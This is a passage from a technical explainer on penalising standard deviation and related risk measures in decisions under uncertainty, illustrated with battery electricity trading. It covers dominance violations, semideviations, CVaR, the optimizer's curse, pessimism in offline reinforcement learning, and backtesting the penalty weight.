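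The penalty can choose a dominated option even when the distributions are symmetric. A coin toss for €0 or €4 dominates a coin toss for €0 or €2, but the two score equally at λ = 1, and the penalty favours the worse one at any higher λ. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński (1999), in *From stochastic dominance to mean-risk models*, prove that a λ below 1 is safe for symmetric distributions. Their test is stricter than dominance, as the chosen option must not be one that every risk-averse person who prefers more money would reject in favour of another. For skewed distributions, a λ below 1/h is safe if no profit is more than h standard deviations above its mean. The free ticket's prize is 3 standard deviations above the mean, so the limit is 1/3, which agrees with the rule for free prizes.

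Price spikes lower this limit. Suppose an operator with a full battery can sell 1 MWh at noon for a certain €70. The evening price will be €75 with 95% probability and €575 with 5% probability. The evening sale has a mean of €100 and a σ of about €109. The spike is 4.4σ above the mean, so only a λ below about 0.23 is guaranteed safe. At λ = 0.5, the evening sale scores 45.5 and the noon sale scores 70, so the operator sells at noon, although the evening price is always at least €5 higher.

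An evening price might follow one normal distribution on ordinary days and one with a much higher mean when a large power station fails. The combined forecast is a mixture of the two, and mixtures of normal distributions are generally not normal. John Chipman and Baron argued that investors can ignore mixtures, because a risk-averse investor who can divide money between two assets would never choose between them at random. But the battery operator does not choose the mixture, which comes from the chance that a power station fails. *Mean-Variance and Expected Utility* makes a similar point about shares, since the outcome of a lawsuit or a political shift can change a firm's distribution of profits.

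### Mean and variance as an approximation

Another defence accepts expected utility as the standard and argues that choosing by mean and variance approximates it. Over a small range of outcomes, any smooth utility curve is almost a parabola, so expected utility depends mainly on the mean and variance. Markowitz (2014), in *Mean–variance approximations to expected utility*, calls it a common mistake to think that the method requires normal returns or quadratic utility. He considers it enough that a careful choice from the efficient set approximately maximises expected utility for a wide variety of risk-averse investors.

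Evidence from financial markets supports mean-variance choices. According to *Mean‐Variance Versus Direct Utility Maximization* (1984), Levy and Markowitz had shown that investors with various utility functions could typically do very well knowing only the mean and variance of each historical return distribution. *Mean-Variance Approximations to Expected Logarithmic Utility* reports that the approximations were very good in every case tested and often gave almost identical portfolios. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński cite a comparison on more than 900 randomly selected share portfolios, in which mean-variance choices were broadly similar to those that passed the stricter test. The main difference was that the mean-variance set kept some portfolios with low means and low variances, the kind a large penalty weight selects.

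Whelan (2026), in *A Simple Expected-Utility Foundation for Mean-Variance Portfolio Choice*, measured how skewness affects portfolio choice, using monthly US returns from 1926 to 2026. Adding a skewness term raised the share of stocks in a stock-bond mix from 40.2% to at most 41.6%. It raised the total amount in risky assets by 8% to 14%, or by 3% to 6% when the investor chose among ten industries. Skewness therefore affected the total amount in risky assets more than the mix of those assets. Whelan notes that the approximation is accurate only if extreme returns are moderate compared with the variance.

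With γ = 0.02, the variance penalty values the evening sale in the spike example at 100 − 0.01 × 11,875 = −€18.75, while the matching utility function, 1 − e^(−0.02x), values it the same as a certain €77.56. The variance penalty approximates the utility function better when the trade is small. For a hundredth of a MWh, both value the sale at about 98.8 cents. The operator can rely on the variance penalty while possible gains are small compared with 1/γ, which is €50 here.

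Making the trade smaller does not help an operator with a fixed λ, because every score shrinks in proportion and the ranking stays the same. At λ = 0.5, the operator still sells at noon even when the trade is only a hundredth of a MWh. Markowitz's defence therefore supports choosing from the efficient set, but not applying one λ to every decision. A dominating choice has a higher mean than the one it dominates, so the dominated choice cannot exclude it from that set. In the spike example both sales are efficient, and an operator who compares them can pick the evening.

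### Rejecting expected utility

Some authors reject the demand that choices maximise expected utility. James Tobin, replying to Borch in 1969, thought that a business practitioner would not be amused by the advice to "consult his utility and his subjective probabilities and then maximize".

In expected utility theory, someone who is indifferent between two choices should also be indifferent to letting a coin decide between them. The penalty violates this principle. With λ = 1, a certain €0 and a gamble with a mean of €10 and a σ of €10 both score 0. A coin toss between them has a mean of €5 and a σ of €8.66, so it scores −3.66. A decision-maker who dislikes the extra uncertainty may find this reasonable.

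Rejecting expected utility does not justify refusing free tickets, however, because the preference for more money over less is a separate assumption, not one of the theory's axioms. Refusing free money is also a poor description of how people behave. *Modifying the Mean-Variance Approach to Avoid Violations of Stochastic Dominance* notes that the mean-variance approach implies choices of dominated options that are not common in the data. It proposes subtracting a multiple of the average shortfall instead, with a weight no greater than 1.

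### Penalising only the shortfalls

Standard deviation also treats unexpected gains and losses alike. The two earlier prices, each with a mean of €90 and a σ of €30, get the same penalised score, although one sometimes rises to €180 and the other sometimes falls to zero. An operator who paid €40 for the electricity always profits at the first price, but loses €40 one time in ten at the second.

In 1959 Markowitz suggested the semivariance, which is the average squared shortfall below the mean, with results above the mean counted as zero. Its square root is the standard semideviation. The absolute semideviation is the average shortfall without squaring, again counting results above the mean as zero. The mean absolute deviation is the average distance from the mean in both directions. Another measure is the gap between the mean and the CVaR, here for the worst 5% of cases. The next table applies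 these measures to the ticket and the two prices.

| Measure of spread | Free ticket | Price with a spike | Price with a crash | Largest weight that never refuses a free prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | €3.00 | €30 | €30 | None |
| Mean absolute deviation | €1.80 | €18 | €18 | 0.5 |
| Absolute semideviation | €0.90 | €9 | €9 | 1 |
| Standard semideviation | €0.95 | €9.5 | €28.5 | 1 |
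| Mean minus CVaR | €1.00 | €10 | €90 | 1 |

With a weight of 1, the ticket scores 0.10 under the absolute semideviation and 0.05 under the standard semideviation, so the operator accepts it. Under CVaR it scores 0, which ties with refusing, and any lower weight gives a positive score. With a weight of 2, the operator refuses it under every measure in the table. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński prove that either semideviation with a weight of up to 1 also passes their stricter test, apart from ties, and that this limit cannot be raised. *On consistency of stochastic dominance and mean–semideviation models* extends the limit of 1 to semideviations that raise the shortfall to higher powers.

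The absolute semideviation counts only shortfalls below the mean, but it still does not separate the spike from the crash. The average shortfall below the mean always equals the average gain above it, so the absolute semideviation is half the mean absolute deviation. It can also be the same for very different gambles. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński compare a coin toss for plus or minus €20 with a gamble that has a 1% chance of gaining €1,000, a 1% chance of losing €1,000, and otherwise leaves wealth unchanged. Both have a mean of zero and an absolute semideviation of €10. They suggest breaking such ties by choosing the gamble with the smaller σ.

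The limit on the weight also restricts how cautious the decision-maker can be. For normal profits, a weight of 1 on the absolute semideviation is equivalent to λ = 0.40, on the standard semideviation to λ = 0.71, and on the CVaR gap to λ = 2.06. An operator who wants the caution of λ = 2 on ordinary days, without refusing free tickets, can use the CVaR gap but neither semideviation. The Californian battery study's objective is equivalent to a weight of 0.3 on the CVaR gap.

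CVaR also gets some choices wrong, because it ignores differences outside the worst cases. An operator who maximises CVaR alone is indifferent to the free ticket. Giving expected profit some weight removes the indifference.

### Holding back after good luck

In the two-step example, the variance penalty led the decision-maker to turn down a free euro after an earlier win. Baier, Piribauer and Starke (2024), in *Risk-averse optimization of total rewards in Markovian models using deviation measures*, asked which other penalties have this effect in problems where rewards are never negative and the process is certain to end. Earlier work had shown that under a variance penalty, once the total so far is high enough, the best policy has to minimise the rewards still to come.

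Penalising the semivariance can also make it optimal to turn down a certain gain. Suppose a coin toss pays €0 or €100, and after a win the decision-maker can take one more euro for certain. Taking it raises the mean from €50 to €50.50. Someone who won nothing is now €50.50 below the mean instead of €50, so the semivariance rises from 1,250 to about 1,275. With a weight of 0.02 on the semivariance, the penalty rises by slightly more than the 50 cents of extra expected reward, so the best plan is to leave the euro. A smaller weight has the same effect when the first prize is larger. Baier and colleagues show that for every positive weight there are problems in which the best policy turns down extra reward.

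The mean absolute deviation avoids the problem if its weight is at most 0.5, and the absolute semideviation does so if its weight is at most 1. Within these limits, once the total so far reaches the highest expected total that any policy could achieve, the policy can maximise the remaining expected reward. Above them, the problem can return. In one example, the process usually ends immediately with no reward, and otherwise pays at least €1. If it ends immediately 90% of the time, each extra euro of expected reward adds €1.80 to the mean absolute deviation. A weight of 0.6 subtracts €1.08 for every euro gained, so the best policy under this penalty collects as little as possible.

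The third option is to penalise shortfalls below a fixed total that the decision-maker chooses in advance, much like Forsyth's one-sided target. An extra euro then never lowers a result's score, so the best policy never turns down extra money, whatever the penalty's weight. The same is true of a committed plan under CVaR with a weight below 1, because such a plan also uses a fixed target.

Some of these penalties also make it worthwhile to randomise. Baier and colleagues give an example with a guaranteed reward of 40 and a gamble that pays 0 or 100 with equal probability. With a penalty of 0.01 times the semivariance, the guaranteed reward scores 40 and the gamble scores 37.5. The best policy takes the gamble with probability about 0.21 and scores about 40.2. Penalising the mean absolute deviation can also require randomising, whereas penalising variance or using the fixed threshold does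 not.

### What the substitutes cost

For a single decision with a list of scenarios, the absolute semideviation and CVaR both lead to linear programmes, which are often easier to solve than a problem with σ. The standard semideviation is harder to compute because the planner has to compare each scenario with a mean that changes with the plan, and then square only the shortfalls.

A planner that learns from samples instead of a fixed list needs more data for the semideviations than for an ordinary average. Kalogerias and Powell (2018), in *Recursive Optimization of Convex Risk Measures*, prove how quickly their algorithm approaches the best choice when costs are convex, meaning that a mixture of two decisions never costs more than the weighted average of their costs. To halve the guaranteed error, the algorithm needs up to 16 times as many samples for the absolute semideviation and 256 times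 as many for the standard semideviation, compared with the usual four times for an expected cost. These guarantees cover difficult cases, and the algorithm may do better in practice.

Sequential problems take still more computation. For the mean absolute deviation, Baier and colleagues have to solve a quadratic programme that can be exponentially larger than the original problem. Even for a fixed policy, the exact mean absolute deviation is hard to calculate in general, although the variance is easy. With a fixed threshold, they need only ordinary dynamic programming and include the total so far in the state. On a desktop computer, they solved problems with about 200,000 states in under 200 seconds for the mean absolute deviation. For the fixed threshold, a problem with about 18 million states grew to 240 million and took about 40 minutes. They did not test whether the resulting policies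 behave sensibly in applications.

Rare events make every measure depend on a few observations. If a spike occurs on 5% of evenings, an operator with 30 evenings of data has about a 21% chance of having seen none, and the estimated σ would then leave out the spike. CVaR has the same problem with rare crashes, and it uses only the worst 5% of days, about 18 a year. Han and colleagues find a similar trade-off for the measures they study, where greater sensitivity to risk comes with larger estimation error.

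## Grounds for a particular penalty weight

An operator who penalises standard deviation (σ) must choose a penalty weight, λ. In the running example with a penalty on every hour, an operator with λ = 0.5 sells in the evening, and one with λ = 2 never buys. People justify a particular λ by how sure they want to be of reaching some profit, how much they dislike risk, what other investments pay for bearing risk, or how much their forecasts overestimate the value of the options they pick. For a single battery trade, these arguments lead to weights from below 0.001 to above 4.

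### How sure the operator wants to be

A normally distributed profit exceeds its mean minus 1.645σ 95% of the time. With λ = 1.645, the penalised score is a profit that the operator should beat on 19 days out of 20. Baumol's floor is also a mean minus a multiple of σ. If the operator has paid a known €40 in the morning, the 95% floor is €13.55 for the noon sale and €0.65 for the evening sale, so the operator sells at noon. The evening sale has the higher floor only if λ is below 1, meaning a confidence level below about 84%.

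These levels depend on the shape of the distribution. The two earlier prices both have a mean of €90 and a σ of €30. A normally distributed price with the same mean and σ has a 95% level of €40.65. The price that sometimes crashes to zero falls below this on 10% of days, but the price that sometimes spikes to €180 never does.

An operator who knows only the mean and the variance can use Cantelli's inequality. For any distribution, the chance that profit falls λσ or more below its mean is at most 1/(1 + λ²). The proof has three steps:

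1. Let Y be the shortfall below the mean, which averages zero and has variance σ². For any positive number u, whenever Y is at least λσ, (Y + u)² is at least (λσ + u)².
2. The chance of such a shortfall, multiplied by (λσ + u)², therefore cannot exceed the average of (Y + u)², which is σ² + u².
3. The chance is thus at most (σ² + u²)/(λσ + u)². This limit is lowest at u = σ/λ, where it equals 1/(1 + λ²).

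For a 5% chance, 1 + λ² must be 20, so λ is √19.

| Confidence level | λ if profit is normal | λ for any distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.28 | 3.00 |
| 95% | 1.645 | 4.36 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 9.95 |

The inequality cannot be tightened without more information. For example, the crash price has exactly a 10% chance of falling to zero, which is 3σ below its mean. But the protection can mean forgoing profit. With λ = 4.36, the noon sale scores −€13.60, so the operator leaves the battery empty. The operator would also refuse any free prize with less than a 95% chance of paying out.

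If the operator sets a 95% confidence level for each of 24 independent hourly prices, all 24 prices stay above their levels on only 29% of days. The profit from a purchase and a sale is safer than the hourly levels imply, because the two price errors partly cancel. Suppose the morning price is also uncertain and the operator applies λ = 1.645 to each hour. If the errors are independent and normal, profit exceeds the penalised score on 98.1% of days for the evening trade and 99.0% for the noon trade. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it does so on 99.4% and 99.95% of days.

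A confidence level can also lead to choices that are hard to defend on other grounds. *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection* (Arzac, 1974) considers an investor who maximises expected wealth while limiting the probability of ending below a survival level. In its example, the investor divides money between two assets, and three mixtures are each best under some limit.

| Share in the first asset | Expected wealth | Chance of ending below the survival level |
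|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.89 | 35% |
| 67% | 0.97 | 55% |
| 100% | 1.12 | 75% |

Arzac compared these with the choices of someone who values every euro of wealth equally but deducts a fixed amount c if wealth falls below the survival level. He relied on Markowitz's proof that only utility functions of this kind rank choices by expected wealth and the chance of ruin alone. Moving from 50% to 67% adds 0.08 to expected wealth and 20 percentage points to the chance of ruin, so it is worthwhile only if c is below 0.4. Moving on to 100% adds 0.15 for another 20 points, which is worthwhile if c is below 0.75. Anyone who prefers 67% to 50% therefore prefers 100% to both, so no value of c makes 67% the best choice.

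The problem disappears if the assets are normally distributed and their means are above the survival level. Arzac argued that even then, nobody can say in advance which confidence level is right for an investor. The investor has to see what each level costs in expected wealth before choosing.

### How much the operator dislikes risk

Expected utility theory replaces the confidence level with a measure of the operator's aversion to risk. Take the utility function 1 − e^(−γx) and a normal profit with mean m. The average of e^(−γx) is

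e^(−γm + γ²σ²/2) = e^(−γ(m − γσ²/2)),

which is also its value for a certain profit of m − (γ/2)σ². The operator should therefore deduct (γ/2)σ² for risk. A deduction of λσ is the same amount only if

λ = γσ/2.

With γ = 0.02 per euro, the matching λ is 0.1 for a σ of €10, 0.3 for €30 and 3 for €300. These weights correctly value a trade that the operator must accept or reject as a whole. When the operator chooses a point on a curved frontier, the matching weight is γσ, which is twice as large.

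Pratt (2013), in *Risk aversion in the small and in the large*, a reprint of an article from 1964, introduced a measure of risk aversion that extends this result to other utility functions. The textbook chapter *Risk Aversion* derives the approximation by writing the utility of the certain equivalent as a straight line around the mean, and the expected utility as a parabola. Setting the two equal gives

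deduction ≈ ½ × r × σ²,

where r is minus the second derivative of the utility function divided by the first. The approximation needs a small variance and few extreme outcomes.

For an operator with logarithmic utility, r is one divided by their wealth. If that wealth is €100,000, the operator would deduct less than half a cent for the evening sale's σ of €30, which corresponds to a λ of 0.00015. An operator ten times as averse to risk would still have a λ of only 0.0015.

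A typical weight implies an implausible attitude to risk. A λ of 0.5 at a σ of €30 requires a γ of 1/30. A person with that γ would refuse a coin toss that could lose them €21, however large the prize. The utility argument therefore supports a substantial λ only when the possible losses are large compared with the operator's wealth.

To find γ, an adviser can ask for the largest amount R at which the person would accept an even chance of winning R or losing half of it. Under exponential utility, γ is about 0.96/R, so someone whose limit is €48 has a γ of 0.02. The adviser can also ask what certain sum the person values as much as a coin toss for €100 or nothing. An answer of €45 implies a γ of about 0.004.

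The answers are hard to carry over to larger stakes. With a γ of 0.004, the same person should accept about €173 for a coin toss that pays €10,000 or nothing, and few people would sell it for so little. Holt and Laury began *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* by observing that experimental research had "provided little guidance" on risk aversion.

The right measure of risk also depends on the decision. Heller and Schreiber (2020) proved in *Short-Term Investments and Indices of Risk* that all risk-averse people rank brief investments in the same order if the investments' value changes continuously. They rank by variance divided by mean when they must accept or reject an investment, but by σ divided by mean when they are valuing an opportunity whose size they can choose. Suppose one trade has a mean of €50 and a σ of €25, and another has a mean of €5 and a σ of €5. The ratio of variance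 to mean is 12.5 for the large trade and 5 for the small one, so a very cautious person may accept only the small one. If people can choose how much to trade, the large one is worth four times as much to any risk-averse person, because its value is proportional to the square of mean/σ. The result does not hold for prices that jump, as electricity prices do.

### What other investments pay for risk

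If the operator can only take a trade or leave it, the penalised score is positive when expected profit divided by σ is greater than λ. The weight λ is then the lowest ratio of reward to risk that the operator will accept, and the operator can look up the ratios that other investments offer. For example, shares with an expected return 6 percentage points above cash and a standard deviation of 20% have a ratio of 0.3 over a year.

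Suppose a one-year project has an expected profit of €50 after financing costs and a σ of €200. Borrowing to buy €1,000 of shares has the same σ and an expected profit of €60, so the shares are the better choice. Unlike the utility argument, this comparison does not require knowing the investor's attitude to risk.

The ratios have to be compared over the same period. The shares' annual ratio of 0.3 is equivalent to 0.3/√365, or about 0.016, over a single day. A battery operator who requires a ratio of 0.3 from each daily trade would reject a strategy with a ratio of 5.7 over a year of independent days, 19 times that of the shares.

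For an investor who already holds the shares, adding a small new risk improves the portfolio's ratio if the risk's own ratio is above 0.3ρ, where ρ is its correlation with the shares. A threshold of 0.3 is therefore too strict for a trade unrelated to the rest of the portfolio. The 0.3 is also uncertain, because even 90 years of returns give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.1.

Companies can apply the same idea to long projects with the penalised present value method, which Fernando Gómez-Bezares developed in the 1980s. The company discounts a project's cash flows at the riskless interest rate, calculates the mean and σ of the resulting present value, and subtracts t times σ from the mean. It accepts the project if the result is positive. More familiar methods adjust for risk by raising the discount rate or reducing the cash flows.

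A simple version sets the penalty weight t to 1.5. If the planner takes the worst and best present values to be 3σ below and above the mean, the penalised value is three quarters of the worst plus one quarter of the best. A project worth between −€100,000 and €500,000 then has a mean of €200,000, a σ of €100,000 and a penalised value of €50,000.

A related version subtracts t times σ from the project's expected rate of return, with t set to the market's ratio of reward to risk, and accepts the project if the result exceeds the return on cash. With a ratio of 0.3 and cash at 2%, a project with an expected return of 9% passes if its σ is 15%, since 9 − 4.5 = 4.5%, and fails if its σ is 30%, since 9 − 9 = 0%. The gap between 1.5 and 0.3 is smaller than it looks, because a ratio of 0.3 a year becomes 0.3 × √25 = 1.5 over 25 independent years. If values are normally distributed, t = 1.5 also corresponds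 to a one-sided confidence level of 93%.

Dividing by σ gives the same accept-or-reject answer as subtracting, but it can rank options badly. Gómez-Bezares and Gómez-Bezares (2015), in *Don't use quotients to calculate performance*, attribute this to the denominators. Two trades that each lose €10 on average, with σs of €10 and €20, have ratios of −1 and −0.5, so the ratio favours the riskier one. Subtracting half of σ gives −15 and −20, which favours the safer one. *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* explains that fund managers can raise their ratios with strategies that resemble options. An operator who copies a published ratio may therefore set λ too high.

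### Forecasts that flatter the chosen option

Even a risk-neutral decision-maker can have a reason to subtract a penalty from forecasts, because a planner who picks the option with the highest forecast from many tends to pick one whose forecast is too high. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof for forecasts that are each right on average:

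1. The chosen option's forecast is at least as high as that of the truly best option, since the planner picked it.
2. The chosen option's true value is no higher than that of the truly best option.
3. The chosen forecast therefore overstates its true value by at least as much as the best option's forecast does. The best option's overstatement averages zero, so the chosen option's average is zero or more.

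If all the options are equally good and their forecast errors are independent and normal with the same σ, the average overstatement is 0.56σ for two options, 0.85σ for three and 1.54σ for ten. It is smaller when one option is clearly better. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced.

| Gap between neighbouring true values | Average overstatement | Chance of picking the best |
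|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85σ | 33% |
| 1σ | 0.54σ | 73% |
| 2σ | 0.21σ | 92% |
| 3σ | 0.07σ | 98% |

An error in the simulation made the figures in the 2006 article much too low, such as 0.22σ for a gap of 1σ. Positive correlation between the errors also reduces the curse. For example, a forecaster who overestimates every hour's electricity price by €10 does not favour any hour over another.

The relevant σ is that of the error in the estimated mean, which is usually smaller than the σ of the price forecast. Suppose the evening price has a σ of €30, which combines a σ of €28 from news that arrives after the forecast with a σ of €10 from a poor estimate of the average. The planner cannot favour an hour because of news that has not arrived yet, so only the €10 contributes to the curse. If the forecast were the true average given everything known in the morning, there would be no curse, however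 uncertain the price.

The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) notes that the curse makes the estimate for the chosen option too optimistic but doesn't necessarily make the choice a bad one. If all forecasts have the same standard deviation σ, subtracting λσ from each leaves the ranking unchanged, but it can change the decision when the planner could also do nothing. Suppose ten trades each truly lose €5 on average, and the forecasts have independent errors with a standard deviation of €10. The highest forecast averages +€10.40, and a planner who trusts it trades 97% of the time. Subtracting 1.54σ reduces this to 19%. If each trade truly earned €5 on average, the same subtraction would make the planner miss about a fifth of the opportunities.

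In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) examined this distinction for companies that test several versions of a product and launch the best. The loss from launching the wrong version depends only on which version the company picks, and in their simulations, picking by plain averages kept that loss lowest. Corrections helped predict the winner's results, but none was best in every situation. They can also make the estimate noisier, leaving a company unable to tell whether the winner is worth the cost of switching.

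### Shrinking instead of subtracting

Smith and Winkler's remedy was to combine each forecast with what the planner believed beforehand. Suppose the true profits of the options have a mean of μ and a standard deviation of τ, and a forecast has an error with standard deviation s. If both are normal, the best estimate of the true profit is

μ + b × (forecast − μ), with b = τ²/(τ² + s²).

Shrinkage barely changes an accurate forecast but moves an inaccurate one most of the way to the common mean. *SAGE* (2026) provides realistic figures from a program that tests changes to the instructions given to language models. The average change improved results by 1.02%, with a τ (the standard deviation of true effects) of 1.88 points and a typical error of 3.05 points. This makes b, the weight on the measured value, about 0.28, so a measured gain of 8% becomes an estimate of about 2.9%.

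If all the errors are equal, neither shrinking nor subtracting changes the ranking. The next table compares the two methods when the errors differ, with μ = €30 and τ = €10.

| Option | Forecast profit | Error s | Shrunk forecast | Forecast − 1.2s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €40 | €5 | €38.00 | 34 |
| B | €50 | €15 | €36.15 | 32 |
| C | €25 | €5 | €26.00 | 19 |
| D | €20 | €15 | €26.92 | 2 |

Both methods rank A above B, although B has the higher forecast. They rank C and D differently. Both have forecasts below the common mean, but D's is lower and less reliable, so D is more likely to be better than its forecast, and shrinking ranks it above C. A penalty ranks C above D at every λ. The weights that would reproduce the shrunk forecasts are 0.40 for A, 0.92 for B, −0.20 for C and −0.46 for D, so a single λ can at best approximate the correction among options with forecasts above the common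 mean.

Shrinking needs a sensible common mean and spread, and Ben-Haim asks where the planner would get these distributions. In his alternative, which has the same form as Roy's safety-first rule, the planner chooses a minimum profit instead of λ. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues at Meta adjust the amount of shrinking to each experiment in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026). They report less bias than existing methods, even when the assumed distribution is substantially wrong.

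### Learning from a fixed set of data

Differences in reliability are often largest in offline reinforcement learning, where a planner learns from records of past decisions and cannot try anything new. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) describes how a poor action that appears only once in the records can look best by luck. The paper's pessimism rule subtracts an allowance for estimation error from each action's estimated value and picks the action with the highest result.

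Suppose an operator has 400 days of results from an old trading rule, which truly earns €30 a day on average, and four days from a new one. Daily profits have a standard deviation of €20, so the standard error of the average is €1 for the old rule and €10 for the new one. The table gives the expected daily loss from sometimes picking the worse rule.

| Way of choosing | New rule truly earns €20 | New rule truly earns €40 |
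|---|---|---|
| Highest average | €1.60 | €1.60 |
| Highest average minus 2 standard errors | €0.03 | €7.87 |
| Highest average plus 2 standard errors | €7.87 | €0.03 |

Pessimism almost removes the loss if the new rule is worse, but it is expensive if the new rule is better. The case for it is stronger when there are many options. If the operator has four days of results from each of 20 new rules, all of which truly earn €20, one of them has the highest average about 96% of the time. Subtracting two standard errors from each new rule's average reduces this to about 5%.

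*On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) proves that the pessimistic, neutral and optimistic rules all have nearly the best possible worst-case loss, and that no rule is best in every situation. In the paper's simulations with two options, pessimism and optimism were each better in half the cases. As the number of options grew, pessimism became the best rule in almost all cases.

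Pessimism also has a guarantee that the other rules lack. Suppose each estimate is within its allowance of the true value:

1. The chosen option's true value is at least its estimate minus its allowance.
2. This lower bound is at least as high as the best option's lower bound, because the planner chose the highest.
3. The best option's lower bound is at most two allowances below its true value.

The loss is therefore at most twice the best option's allowance, however unreliable the other estimates are. Jin and colleagues extended this to sequences of decisions, where the total loss is at most twice the sum of the allowances along the best policy's path.

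The allowance has to grow with the number of options, since each one is another chance for a lucky error. Xiao and colleagues use √(2 ln(k/δ)) standard errors for k options, where δ is the accepted probability that some estimate lies outside its allowance. With δ at 5%, this is 2.7 standard errors for two options, 3.5 for 24 and 4.5 for 1,000. Standard errors shrink as data accumulate, so for 24 options with daily results, the allowance equals a λ of about 0.18 on the σ of a single day's result after one year and about 0.09 after four.

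More recent work has sharpened these results. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) summarises the guarantee as a limit on the planner's loss that depends only on how much it underestimates the best policy. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, show that a pessimistic method needs close to the least data possible, apart from logarithmic factors. It works even when the data are too few to estimate how every action affects the next state. The main part of its penalty is proportional to the estimated standard deviation of the future value, divided by the square root of the number of observations. A planner who cares only about expected profit therefore penalises a standard deviation. The drawback, according to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that the policy avoids actions with little data even if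 their true value is high.

A risk-averse planner can be cautious about both risk and estimation error. In *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026), the planner scores each policy by a measure of risk, then subtracts a separate allowance for the error in that score. For a battery, the result would be expected profit minus λσ minus the allowance, and only the allowance would shrink as the records grew.

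The pessimism argument is weaker for a battery operator whose trades are too small to move the market. The operator sees the price in every hour, whether or not it traded, so its records cover all hours equally. With equal amounts of data and equally variable results, every rule in the table picks the option with the highest average. An allowance can still change the choice between noon and evening, because evening prices vary more, so the same number of days gives a less accurate average.

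## Tuning the weight on past data

For a single battery trade, the theoretical arguments give penalty weights from below 0.001 to above 4. An operator with a few years of records can try to narrow that range by backtesting, which means checking what each weight would have earned. Backtesting is easy, but the usual amount of data is often too little to distinguish one weight from the next.

### Running the rule over past days

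The procedure has six steps:

1. Divide the record into an earlier period for choosing the weight and a later one for testing it.
2. For each day in the earlier period, produce the forecast and its standard deviation (σ) using only data that existed when the operator had to decide. A σ measured over the whole period breaks this rule, because it includes errors that had not yet happened.
3. Run the decision rule with every weight on a grid, such as 0, 0.25 and 0.5, and value the trades at the actual prices. Each weight needs its own continuous run, because a cautious operator may start the next day with a different amount of stored energy.
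4. For each weight, calculate the mean and σ of the daily profits and plot one against the other.
5. Pick a weight by a rule chosen beforehand.
6. Run the chosen weight and a weight of zero on the later period, once.

Step 4 uses the σ of actual profits because a large penalty on the forecast σ may do little to steady them. Suppose the earlier period gives these results for one battery.

| λ | Mean daily profit | σ of daily profit | Mean divided by σ |
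|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | €50 | €100 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | €49 | €88 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | €45 | €72 | 0.63 |
| 0.75 | €38 | €58 | 0.66 |
| 1 | €30 | €48 | 0.63 |
| 1.5 | €14 | €28 | 0.50 |

An operator whose lender accepts a σ of at most €75 should choose λ = 0.5, the most profitable weight within that limit. An operator who will give up at most 5% of profit should choose 0.25. A weight of 0.75 gives the best ratio of mean to σ. An operator who picks the rule after seeing the table can therefore justify any of these weights.

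The best-ratio rule suits a fund that can enlarge its position until it reaches the risk it wants. A battery has a fixed capacity, so its operator cannot turn a better ratio into more profit, and λ = 0.75 reduces its income by 24%. The ratio is still useful for ruling out weights. At λ = 1.5, profit and σ are both 72% lower than at λ = 0, so the operator could match both by using 28% of the battery and ignoring the forecast's σ.

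If the operator adjusts the weight after a disappointing result in the later period, that period becomes part of the tuning data, and the operator needs new data for a test. An operator who expects the market to change can instead choose a weight on two years of data, use it for the next three months, then move both windows forward by three months and repeat. Together, the three-month periods form a long test in which each day's weight was chosen from earlier data.

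### How many days it takes to tell two weights apart

In the table, λ = 0 earns €5 a day more than λ = 0.5. Both rules trade at the same prices, so their profits rise and fall together. With a correlation of about 0.8, the daily difference between them has a σ of €60. The standard error of the average difference, meaning its typical error, is 60/√n after n days. An average of €5 is 1.96 standard errors from zero, the usual threshold for statistical significance, when

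√n = 1.96 × 60/5 = 23.5,

so the operator needs about 550 days.

If the true difference is €5, a test on 550 days of data detects it only half the time, because the measured difference is as likely to be below €5 as above it. To detect it 80% of the time, the operator needs about 1,130 days, or just over three years.

| Days of data | Standard error of the difference | Chance that the less profitable weight looks better |
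|---|---|---|
| 90 | €6.3 | 21% |
| 365 | €3.1 | 6% |
| 553 | €2.6 | 2.5% |
| 1,130 | €1.8 | 0.3% |

These figures assume independent days. If each day's difference has a correlation of 0.3 with the previous day's, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each extra day between them, 550 days become about 1,030. Comparing the two weights on different days requires many more days, because the common movement in prices no longer cancels. An operator who used λ = 0 in some years and λ = 0.5 in others would need about 2,300 days of each.

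The standard deviation σ of daily profit is easier to estimate than the mean. When profits are normally distributed, the standard error of an estimated σ is σ/√(2n), which is less than €4 for a σ of €100 and a year of daily data. The fall in σ from €100 to €72 is therefore clear within a few months, while the €5 cost in mean profit remains uncertain for years, so a short backtest can show the reduction in risk but miss its cost. Price spikes make σ harder to estimate, because a single extreme day can dominate the measured value.

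The optimizer's curse also applies to choosing the weight. The weight with the highest measured profit on the grid probably benefited from luck, so its profit in the later period is a fairer estimate of what it will earn. A fine grid adds little because a year of data cannot show whether 0.45 is better than 0.5.

### Why λ and σ have to be judged together

The decision rule uses λ and σ only as a product. Doubling every σ and halving λ gives exactly the same trades, so a backtest cannot determine either one separately. If a forecaster's real errors are 1.5 times as large as the stated σ, an operator with λ = 1 deducts €1 for each euro of stated σ but only €0.67 for each euro of real σ. With a variance penalty, the effective weight falls further, by a factor of 1.5 squared, so a γ of 1 acts like 0.44.

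If the forecaster always understates σ by the same factor, tuning corrects the mistake, because a larger λ scores better in the backtest. But the tuned weight fits only that forecaster. An operator who switches to a well-calibrated forecast and keeps the old λ will be 1.5 times as cautious as before. Comparing such a weight with a confidence level or the Sharpe ratio of shares is also misleading.

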